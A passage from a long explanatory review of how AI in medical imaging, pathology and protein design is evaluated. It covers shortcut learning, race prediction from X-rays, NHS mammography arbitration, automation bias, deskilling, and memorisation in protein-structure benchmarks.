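| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
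| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the differences between the hospitals increased, the network did better on their patients and worse on patients in Indiana. The Indiana data included only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure there could be off by about 0.09, but the pattern is what one would expect if the network used the hospital as a cue.

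A shortcut can inflate a score without making the model worse elsewhere. With the real pneumonia rates, the network trained on both hospitals did at least as well in Indiana (0.815) as networks trained on Mount Sinai alone (0.756) or the NIH alone (0.725).

Testing a model at a new hospital can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut doesn't also work there. For example, doctors treat a pneumothorax, air around the lung, by inserting a tube into the chest. Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the pneumothorax. It would then do well at any hospital on patients who had already been treated, but miss the condition in untreated patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

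Researchers can look for this by scoring patients with and without tubes separately. Scoring the two hospitals separately would also have exposed the pneumonia network's shortcut, without any data from Indiana. But this only works if researchers know which groups to separate. A network could also distinguish Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without error. The team learned only afterwards that this was because the departments used machines from different manufacturers and the hospital stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed.

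### Recognising race

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict American patients' self-reported race, which radiologists generally believe is almost impossible to tell from a medical image. The networks reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. The signal they used carried over to new hospitals, but nobody could find its source.

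The researchers then tested possible explanations by trying to predict race from each one without the images. Body-mass index gave an AUC of 0.55, the patient's diagnoses at most 0.61, and breast density combined with age 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached only 0.65. The networks could still predict race when the team trained and tested them on X-rays from a single hospital or a single type of machine.

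Next, because Black patients have denser bones on average, the team dimmed the brightest parts of the chest X-rays, which removed most of the information about bone density. The AUC for identifying Black patients was still 0.96. The team also filtered out everything except the finest detail, and the networks could still identify race. Radiologists could not even recognise these images as X-rays, according to *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study.

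The earlier version also gives results for X-rays divided into nine squares. Blacking out any one square left the AUC for identifying white patients at 0.90 or 0.91. When the model was given only one square, the AUC ranged from 0.60 to 0.88, depending on the square. The signal is therefore spread over much of the image rather than confined to a single marker in a corner, but these results don't show whether it comes from the body or from how staff took the image.

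Other researchers have found weaker signals. In a study by Jabbour and colleagues of 1,296 patients' chest X-rays, the AUC for race was only 0.66. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the gap with their own results. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) tested networks on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at a new institution, but their race predictions were less accurate and did not carry over well. The team concluded that the networks had predicted race through other characteristics that differ between racial groups. Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias in vital signs?* that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, so images may not be necessary.

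A model trained to find disease may use race in its diagnoses. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease on chest X-rays, froze it, and trained only a new final layer to predict race. This layer reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. The disease network had therefore kept information related to race, but this doesn't prove that its diagnoses depended on that information. To prove that, researchers would have to change the racial signal without changing the signs of disease, and no filter Banerjee's team tried could do so without badly degrading the image.

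Subgroup analysis avoids this difficulty by measuring the harm directly. Researchers calculate a model's errors separately for each group of patients and don't need to know what the model responds to. Gichoya and colleagues cite work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues in which chest X-ray models wrongly cleared Black patients and women more often than white patients and men. A radiologist reviewing the same X-rays one at a time could easily miss this pattern, particularly without knowing the patients' race. However, the comparison depends on an accurate reference standard. If doctors miss more disease in one group and their reports provide the labels, a model that repeats their mistakes will appear to treat the groups equally.

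### Labels that the image should not contain

In 2024, Brandon Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health, an American hospital system, deliberately trained networks on an absurd task, predicting from knee X-rays which patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks were 73% accurate for beer and 63% for beans, according to ZME Science. Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer* reports that the team used over 25,000 X-rays and ruled out chance as the explanation.

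The networks used differences between clinics and X-ray machines, and could even learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. Attempts to remove these shortcuts had little success, because a network that could no longer use one would start using another. Some of the signal may also have come from the knees themselves. Men tend to have larger knees than women and to drink more beer, so recognising sex would help a network predict beer drinking.

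A negative control is a test in which a sound method should find nothing. Researchers can run one by training the same type of network on the same images to predict something irrelevant, such as whether the patient drinks beer. If that network does nearly as well as the one trained to predict a disease, the disease result needs much stronger support. The control shows which scores are possible without any relevant information, but not whether the disease network used the same shortcuts. A low score doesn't rule out shortcuts either, because one that helps to predict disease may be useless for predicting beer drinking.

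The X-rays in Hill's study came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a public collection also used for ALG-P, the network that predicted knee pain. ALG-P's developers saw no sign that it relied on which clinic took the X-ray, but Hill's results make that less reassuring, because a model that doesn't use one shortcut may still use others.

A surprising prediction can also be sound. Poplin and colleagues' network could tell men from women very accurately by their retinas, though eye doctors had no more reason to expect this than radiologists had to expect that a knee X-ray could predict whether a patient eats beans. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (2023) describes this work as a discovery, and Gichoya and colleagues cite several studies that predicted sex and other characteristics from retinal images.

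Recognising the clinic is a poor explanation for the network's ability to predict a patient's sex from retinal photographs. Most eye clinics photograph both men and women with the same cameras, so knowing the clinic would do little to help predict sex. Sex also affects anatomy throughout the body, so it could plausibly affect the retina. These arguments suggest that the retina contains a real signal, but they don't identify it. They also don't extend to the network's predictions of smoking or heart disease, because rates of both can differ a lot between clinics.

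### Covering and changing parts of the image

If a model can still detect a lung disease after researchers cover the lungs in the image, it must be using something other than the lungs. *Mask of Truth* (2025) applied this test to several kinds of medical image. On chest X-rays, the scores gave strong evidence of shortcuts. On retinal photographs, the scores for detecting glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, showed no sign of shortcuts. But other analyses suggested that a network could focus on the right part of the eye and still use the wrong feature there.

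Masking therefore works best for detecting shortcuts outside the diseased area, such as the metal token. It can't rule out shortcuts inside that area, such as an imaging machine's characteristic texture, which covers the whole image, including the lungs.

Checking where a model locates disease has a similar limit. The program in the NHS breast screening study marked the right lesion in more than half of the interval cancers it flagged, which suggests that it often responded to the tumour. This check is only possible if the program gives a location, which REDMOD does not, and if someone later establishes where the disease was. A correct location can also be misleading. A chest tube is on the same side as the pneumothorax it treats, so a network that detects tubes would often mark the correct lung.

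Many networks do not mark lesions, so researchers calculate a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affected the output. These maps are weak evidence. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) points out that Hill's team obtained saliency maps even for the network that predicted who avoided refried beans. A doctor who saw one without knowing the task might well have found a medical reason for the highlighted areas.

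Researchers can also change one thing in an image and see how the model responds. *RoentMod* (2026) describes a program that adds a chosen disease to a healthy chest X-ray. Adding one disease also raised the probabilities that existing models gave for others, which suggests that the models had learned that certain diseases tend to occur together. Some of these increases may be reasonable, because fluid in the lungs and pneumonia can both produce cloudy areas. The test also assumes that the program changes nothing else in the image. But unlike masking, the test can find shortcuts inside the lungs.

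Such tests matter more as developers build on foundation models, large networks trained on many images that others then adapt to particular tasks. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026), which presents software for detecting shortcuts, warns that one shortcut in a foundation model can spread to many of the programs built on it.

### A signal that pathologists learned

If people can learn to see what a model has found, they can test the finding without the model. This has happened with the bowel cancer model that Wulczyn and colleagues trained to predict survival without telling it which features of the tissue to look for. Nine standard features, such as the tumour's grade and how far it had spread, accounted for only 18% of the variation in the model's risk scores.

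To find out what else affected the risk scores, the team used a second network to sort small patches of tissue by appearance into 200 types. The amounts of each type in a patient's slides accounted for 73% of the variation in the scores in one test set and 80% in the other. The type with the highest average risk consisted of small clumps of abnormal-looking tumour cells next to fat. The amount of this tissue predicted death within five years almost as well as the full model, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68 in the two test sets, compared with 0.70 and 0.69 for the full model.

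The feature predicted survival even among tumours that had grown to a similar depth. This comparison tested whether the feature was just another measure of depth, since tumours that grow through the bowel wall reach fat. Two pathologists and three non-pathologists also learned to recognise the feature, sorting 200 patches with accuracies of 87.0% to 95.5%, and one of the non-pathologists scored highest.

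*Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) then tested whether pathologists could use the feature to predict survival. Two pathologists studied example patches and practised on old cases. They then examined slides from 258 patients at a hospital in Monza, Italy, under ordinary microscopes, without knowing the patients' outcomes. They recorded whether the feature was absent, present in one spot, in several spots, or widespread.

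They gave the same one of these four grades in 72% of cases and agreed on whether the feature was widespread in 90%, a kappa of 0.69. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of only 0.23 to 0.28 for detecting tumour cells in small vessels on ordinary slides, a routine task for pathologists.

The table compares patients who had the feature with those who did not, after adjustment for cancer stage. A hazard ratio of 2 means that patients with the feature die at twice the rate of those without it. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

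| Extent of the feature | Patients | Hazard ratio, death from any cause | Hazard ratio, death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One spot | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several spots | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

Within four years, 34 of the 63 patients with the widespread feature had died (54%), compared with 60 of the other 195 (31%). The link with death from any cause remained after the team adjusted for age, tumour grade and other known factors. The evidence on deaths from the cancer is weaker because there were only 36. In the main planned analysis, which grouped "several spots" with "widespread", the feature predicted death from any cause, but its link with death from the cancer could have been due to chance.

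The Italian pathologists' result is much better evidence against a shortcut than a high score from the model would be. Wulczyn and colleagues had trained and tested the model on scanned slides from Graz, in Austria. The pathologists used glass slides from another hospital, so neither the scanner nor the Austrian hospital's practices could have produced their result. But there were only two pathologists, both at one hospital, and they had practised together on its cases.

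Pathologists had also noticed something very similar without AI. They call it SARIFA and define it as tumour cells in direct contact with fat cells. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (2024) concludes that the two ideas arose independently. Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues (2026), in *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, combined results from 5,932 patients and found a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (1.55 to 2.01). All the studies were retrospective, and Reitsam had worked on several of them. One important difference is that a single spot of contact is enough for SARIFA, whereas in Monza the feature found by AI was associated with worse survival only when it was widespread.

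In *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026), a study of more than 4,000 patients, tumours that AI rated high-risk were again more likely to be in direct contact with fat.

However, pathologists have confirmed only one of the model's features. One of the ten tissue types that best explained its scores consisted of out-of-focus areas, which the model associated with lower risk. Those areas mostly contained less aggressive-looking tumour, so the model may have responded to the tissue rather than the blur. All 200 tissue types together left 20% to 27% of the variation in its scores unexplained, and some of that could come from undiscovered shortcuts.

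## Experiments on people who overrule a more accurate model

Pathologists learned to recognise the bowel cancer feature and could then judge it for themselves. Mammogram readers often can't see what a program has reacted to, but in the NHS they still decide which women to recall. A program that detects more cancer than they do helps patients only if they accept its correct flags and reject its false alarms.

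### Arbitration in the NHS

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using the Google program that had outperformed the first reader in the retrospective NHS study. They selected 50,000 women from two London screening centres and analysed 45,602. Most of those excluded had mammograms the program cannot read. They compared the decisions of the two original readers (the human arm) with a reading of the same mammograms in which the program replaced the second reader (the AI arm). One centre sends women to arbitration when the two readers disagree, and the other does so whenever either reader wants a recall.

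The team repeated the arbitration for both arms because old records could not show how arbitrators would respond to the program. Twenty-two NHS readers worked in pairs through 8,732 cases. They looked at each woman's mammograms, including any from her previous screen, and then at the earlier readers' opinions. In the AI arm, they saw the first reader's opinion and the program's boxes around suspicious areas, but no scores. Women counted as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months.

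The table gives the share of women flagged by at least one reader before arbitration, and the share recalled in the end.

| Women | Human arm, before | Human arm, after | AI arm, before | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at this screen (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancer (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Next-round cancer (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
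| No cancer (44,879) | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

Overall, the AI arm was non-inferior in both sensitivity (49.2% against 48.0%) and specificity (96.8% against 96.5%). It halved the number of initial human readings of these mammograms but needed 53% more arbitrations. Warren and colleagues estimate that it would save 36% of reading time at one centre and 44% at the other, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading and allowing for the women whose mammograms the program cannot read.

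But most of the program's potential for earlier detection disappeared in arbitration. Before arbitration, the AI arm had flagged about 124 of the 371 interval and next-round cancers, compared with 51 in the human arm. Afterward, 31 remained flagged in the AI arm and 21 in the human arm, which cut the AI arm's lead from about 73 cancers to 10.

In the human arm, the arbitrators also rejected 26 of the 352 cancers that the screening service had found in real life. Some of the losses in the AI arm therefore probably reflect how these pairs judged mammograms in general, in an experiment where their decisions did not affect patients.

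### Were the readers mistaken?

The pairs overruled the program for 93 women it had correctly flagged. Of these, 13 had cancers found at the original screen, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had next-round cancers. However, the program had flagged 3,124 women without cancer, and in arbitration the pairs correctly overruled it for 2,307 of them.

When readers overruled the program, they were therefore right about 96% of the time. Accepting all 2,400 flags would have recalled about 25 healthy women for each additional woman with cancer and raised the overall recall rate from 3.9% to about 9.2%. By comparison, one in five of the women recalled in the AI arm had cancer. The readers had good reason to reject most of these flags, even though they knew some might be right.

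The program had also often marked the wrong place. Experts who took no part in the arbitration had located the cancers of 84 of the 93 women:

- For 24 women, the program had marked the cancer and nothing else.
- For 20, it had marked the cancer but also healthy tissue.
- Four had more than one cancer, and it had marked one but missed another.
- For 36, it had not marked the cancer at all.

The 24 women with only correct marks are the clearest evidence of human error, though some of their cancers may have been too faint for the readers to recognise.

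Misplaced marks also weaken the claim that the program detects cancers years early. It flagged 27% of all women with interval cancers and 29% of those with next-round cancers, but marked the right spot in only 16% and 15%. The program flags 7% of healthy women, so chance could explain about half of the difference. Another possible cause is that the program scores each box using information from all four images as well as the box itself, so signs of cancer in one place might raise the score of a box somewhere else. The box would then direct the arbitrators to healthy tissue, even though the flag reflected real signs of cancer.

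Earlier mammograms, which the program does not use, gave the readers another reason to disagree. A reader who sees that a suspicious spot has not changed in three years may reasonably dismiss it. Three-quarters of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram, compared with about half of all women arbitrated in the AI arm. The readers reported that it affected their decision in roughly two-thirds of these cases (the paper gives both 65.7% and 71%), not much more than the 60% for all cases with earlier images.

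### Remedies

Warren and colleagues suggest that the program could use earlier mammograms, show whether it has found a mass or calcium deposits, give a confidence score for each box, and mark fewer healthy areas. The overruled cancers averaged 1.27 false marks each, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. These false marks may have distracted the readers or made the correct marks less believable, but the program may also do worse on difficult cancers.

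Scores seem especially useful because, without them, a box that barely passes the threshold looks the same as one the program rates as almost certainly cancer. In the MASAI trial, radiologists saw a risk score as well as marks and found 29% more cancers, though the trial also changed several other things.

The team also recommends more training and feedback on which flags turned out to be right. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. They had watched a ten-minute video and studied 100 examples with answers. In a survey afterwards, 15 of the 21 who responded said they "somewhat trusted" the program, the second-lowest of five options.

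Radiologists may overrule a model less often as they gain experience with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced a program that detects blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the share of the program's positive findings that radiologists rejected fell from 30% at first to 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the program was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully, and the rejection rate alone doesn't show which.

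Another proposal is to skip arbitration and recall women with very high scores. Other women with suspicious results could have extra imaging or an earlier follow-up. The 2,400 women for whom arbitration overruled the program would be good candidates for follow-up, since 3.9% of them had cancer within 39 months, compared with 1.6% of all women in the study. Warren and colleagues did not test any of these remedies.

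### Readers who follow wrong advice

Encouraging readers to trust a program more could also lead them to accept its mistakes, which researchers call automation bias. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

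| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists did much worse with wrong advice than with correct advice. That gap includes any benefit from correct advice, so it overstates the harm from wrong advice. Sánchez points out that the study used a simulated system, so its results may not carry over directly to clinical practice.

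In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI had falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63% normal when they worked alone but only 23% when they saw the AI's marks. Very experienced readers called 63% normal with or without the marks. Each group had only 30 readings, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on the experienced readers.

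A real mammography program can also lead experienced readers to miss cancers. In Taib, Partridge and colleagues' *Automation bias in action* (2026), ten NHS readers with a median of 14 years' experience read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. For the 14 cancers the program had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at these mammograms slightly less intently when using AI.

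On 14 mammograms of healthy women where the program had raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity rose from 21% when they worked alone to 39% with the program. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a mammogram on which the program marked three spots, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when they worked alone, but only two did with the program. The low scores may have reassured the readers, which would be a reason to display them.

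The experiment had no group that read the mammograms twice without AI. If the readers were less willing to recall women the second time, their sensitivity would fall and their specificity would rise, as happened here. The 32-point drop in sensitivity is large enough that the program was probably at least partly responsible. However, the researchers deliberately included many cases that the program got wrong (28 of the 60), so the drop does not show how many cancers readers would miss in ordinary screening.

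### Radiologists who gain little from good advice

Doctors can also give accurate advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients. They estimated the probability of disease with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The reference was the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

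The AI's predictions matched this panel's assessments more closely than those of 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. Optimally combining its predictions with the radiologists' estimates would have given an AUC of 0.88. Seeing the predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their average error by 4%.

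To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how a radiologist revises an estimate:

log(new odds) = b × log(weight of the AI's evidence) + d × log(old odds).

The weight of the evidence is how many times more likely the AI's prediction would be if the patient had the disease than if they did not. Someone who combined the information correctly would have b = d = 1. The best-fitting values for the radiologists were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88.

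Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI provides independent evidence that multiplies those odds by 4. The radiologist should then arrive at even odds, or 50%, but with the estimated values arrives at only about 30%.

The radiologists' estimates got worse when the AI was uncertain. Giving the AI too little weight would not explain this, because it would only make the AI's advice less useful. The researchers attribute the decline to radiologists treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist may be fairly sure that an X-ray shows disease, while the AI puts the probability at 40%. That is higher than for an average patient, so the radiologist may take it as confirmation. But if the AI usually gives much higher probabilities to X-rays that look this suspicious, 40% is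 a reason for doubt.

In about a quarter of readings, ignoring the overlap did not exaggerate the AI's evidence, and the AI's advice reduced the average error by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 52%, ignoring the overlap did exaggerate the evidence, and the advice raised the error by 0.032. In the other 23%, it made evidence against disease look like evidence for it, or the reverse, and the advice raised the error by 0.042. These effects almost cancel out, which explains why the radiologists gained nothing on average.

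*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes another experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight. This finding is compatible with automation bias, because a reader who cannot tell when a program is right may reject good advice in one case and accept bad advice in another.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the information better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist working without it. The AI alone did best when it was confident there was no disease, and radiologists did better when it was uncertain. If missing a disease is very harmful, the best division in their model still involves radiologists in 51% of cases. These results support letting a program clear some patients, but not letting it recall women without arbitration, because very few of the patients had high AI scores. The program dates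 from 2019, so a newer one might justify a different division.

### Loss of skill

Arbitration depends on readers recognising false alarms, and they may lose some of that ability if they rely on AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas. The centres used the AI only on randomly chosen days, so the researchers could see how the doctors performed without it.

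The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the examinations done without AI in the three months afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

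The study compared two periods, so something other than the use of AI may have changed between them. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes in Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI arrived. Busier doctors might find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill for doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They may instead have become less attentive on days without AI.

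A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after the use of AI, and measured how often each found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
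| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. After it was removed, their rate was still higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappeared after adjustment for which doctor did each examination. Among the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times those before (0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89) in the Polish study. The ranges overlap, so a small loss of skill remains possible. The studies also used different AI products and counted different growths, and three of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed.

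### Replacing both human readers

If readers reject many of a program's correct flags, a health service could let the program decide alone. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) simulated this for British women invited to breast screening from age 50. It measured health in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. The table compares each method with the current system of two readers over a woman's lifetime.

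| Who reads the mammogram | Change in cost per woman | Change in QALYs per woman | Breast cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | None | None | 1,545 |
| One human and AI | −£31 | +0.00019 | 1,506 |
| Two humans and AI | +£73 | +0.00023 | 1,491 |
| AI alone | −£160 | +0.00009 | 1,535 |

In the model, AI alone has a 100% probability of being the most cost-effective choice at £20,000 per QALY, almost entirely because it saves money. The gain of 0.00009 QALYs amounts to about 47 minutes of healthy life, worth £1.80 at that threshold, and its confidence interval includes a loss. Adding one human reader to the AI would prevent another 29 deaths per 100,000 women but cost more than £1 million for each additional QALY.

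The savings are plausible because a human reading costs about £25 and an AI reading about £6, including equipment and oversight. The AI price comes from a different product, but AI alone remained the most cost-effective choice when Hill and Roadevin doubled that price.

The assumptions about health are less secure. The accuracy figures come from ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which humans and a program from the South Korean company Lunit read the same women's mammograms. Hill and Roadevin applied the relative differences in accuracy to British readers, although Sweden screens women every two years and Britain every three. They also assumed that AI finds cancers at the same stages as human readers, overdiagnoses at the same rate, and stays equally accurate over time. The last assumption can fail badly without recalibration, as it did in the live NHS test, where Google's program flagged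 far more women than expected.

Removing the human readers would also remove a check on false alarms. In Warren and colleagues' study, Google's program flagged 7% of healthy women, twice the 3.5% that human readers recalled after arbitration. A higher threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more cancers. EDITH, the large British trial, will not settle whether AI should read mammograms alone, because humans make the final decision in all three of its groups.

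## General-purpose models judged by panels, outcomes and experiments

The mammography programs and AlphaFold each do one job. General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude learn from text and code on almost every subject, and people use them for medical advice, research and, more recently, work on proteins. Researchers test them with the same kinds of evidence, but two problems are worse for these models. Their training data may include the answers to a test, and many of their tasks have no single right answer.

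### Protein designs tested in the laboratory

In 2026 both companies reported that their models could design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target and may lead to new drugs. A laboratory can make the protein and measure whether it binds, so nobody has to judge the design by eye.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, from August, reports working binders for 14 of 15 targets, with 22% to 35% of designs binding. The hardest target was maltose-binding protein, which has an unusually smooth surface. Tests confirmed binding for none of 90 designs against it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

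Claude had help from other software and from its prompt. According to Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), it ran open-source programs for designing proteins and predicting their structures, with up to $10,000 of computing per target. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, describes a single prompt that contained the working knowledge of a design project but no binding site or starting sequence for any target. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, credits the high success rate mainly to ESMFold2, a new structure predictor that the prompt told Claude to use to score its designs. If that is right, human designers using ESMFold2 might do as well. The laboratory results show that the proteins bind, but not how much Claude contributed to the success.

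In November, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* claimed that OpenAI's models can design proteins using only reasoning and general-purpose code. GPT-6.2 designed binders for five targets. The protein company Onava tested 322 of these designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound. *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the comparison is rough.

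According to the same report, specialised models supplied the amino acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and chose which candidates to test. A good filter can raise the success rate of mediocre designs, so to find out what GPT-6.2 contributed, researchers could put shapes from another source through the same sequence model and filter. OpenAI's models had a much higher success rate when they redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibody fragments). Of 182 new sequences, 128 bound (70%), but here the models started from proteins that already worked.

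OpenAI also tested its models on 14 kinds of computational protein task, including structure prediction. A Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), lists predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence among the weak points, and notes that memorisation may have affected some of the benchmark scores. On another task, GPT-6.2 placed small molecules on proteins correctly in 93% of cases, compared with 50% for the specialised program DiffDock-L. This result can't be interpreted without a check for memorisation, because the model could have seen the answers in published structures.

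### Predicting structures without AlphaFold

Dream-Folding-Bench, which Zheng published in December 2026, tests structure prediction directly. It tests 12 coding agents (models that can write and run programs) from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on proteins from CASP16, the 2024 round of the blind prediction experiment. Each agent gets the proteins' sequences and has a fixed amount of time to predict the position of every atom. The agents may not use other neural networks, which rules out AlphaFold.

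In the open-book version, the agents could search databases of sequences and structures. The best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, had a mean GDT_TS of 56.9. Without the databases, the best mean was 24.1, far below the score of about 50 that usually indicates a correct fold, although a few individual predictions could still have been good.

With the databases, an agent can look for a protein that has a similar sequence and a known structure, then adapt that structure, as biologists did for decades before AlphaFold. The agents scored nearly as well as AlphaFold 3 on targets that had a close match of this kind. When the search found no match, their mean score was less than half of AlphaFold 3's. The open-book average therefore depends heavily on how many targets have such a match.

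The agents also had no reliable way to tell a good attempt from a bad one. They could score their predictions with Rosetta, a long-established program that estimates how stable a protein shape is, or with a traditional force field, a set of formulas for the forces between atoms. But using these scores to choose the better of two attempts was barely more accurate than choosing at random. A specialised system can do better. Mao and Yang report that the team behind EnsembleFold also came first at estimating the accuracy of predicted complexes in CASP17.

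Zheng concludes that people have greatly underestimated coding agents. This is fair relative to what people expected of language models, but much less so relative to AlphaFold. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* mentions a benchmark on which general models beat the best automatic methods from the early rounds of CASP. This is an achievement, but those methods are a weak baseline in 2026.

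Developers can also attach a specialised predictor to a language model. *Calpha* (2026) describes a version of the open model Qwen that passes its internal representation of a protein to a separately trained structure network. The system's average TM-score was 0.900 on one set of structures from the Protein Data Bank, but 0.635 on CASP16 domains. TM-scores run from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 usually indicates the right fold. Protein training lowered the model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 77.4% to 70.3%.

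### Did the model predict the structure or remember it?

The CASP16 structures were secret in 2024, but they may since have entered the training data of models released in late 2026, so the test may no longer be blind for those models. Suppose a model has memorized 60 of the 100 proteins in a benchmark. It scores 90 on each of those and 30 on each of the 40 that were not in its training data. Its average is 66, but a biologist with a new protein should expect a score of 30.

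Ouyang tried to separate recall from the ability to work out a structure by asking Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model with restricted access, to fold proteins as a human expert would, and checking its written reasoning for signs of memorisation. Ouyang concluded that such models rely on recall. Reading the reasoning can catch a model that names the protein and then describes its published structure. It is less reliable for ruling out recall, because a model may use a memorised structure without mentioning it.

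In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) tested 22 language models on protein sequences, rather than structures, without relying on what the models said about themselves. The test used 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea, in 167 families of unknown function, none of which has a solved structure or more than three papers. Each model received the beginning of a protein and had to continue it, and Tu scored the first amino acid it wrote. The model then did the same with a shuffled copy of the protein, which has the same amino acids in a random order. The shuffled copy is a negative control, because a model that only knows which amino acids are common should do equally well on both.

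Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real proteins and 9% on the shuffled ones. The table gives that difference for several models, including two trained only on proteins.

| Model | Accuracy on real minus shuffled proteins, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B (protein model) | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B (protein model) | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.4 |
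| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.1 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.9 |

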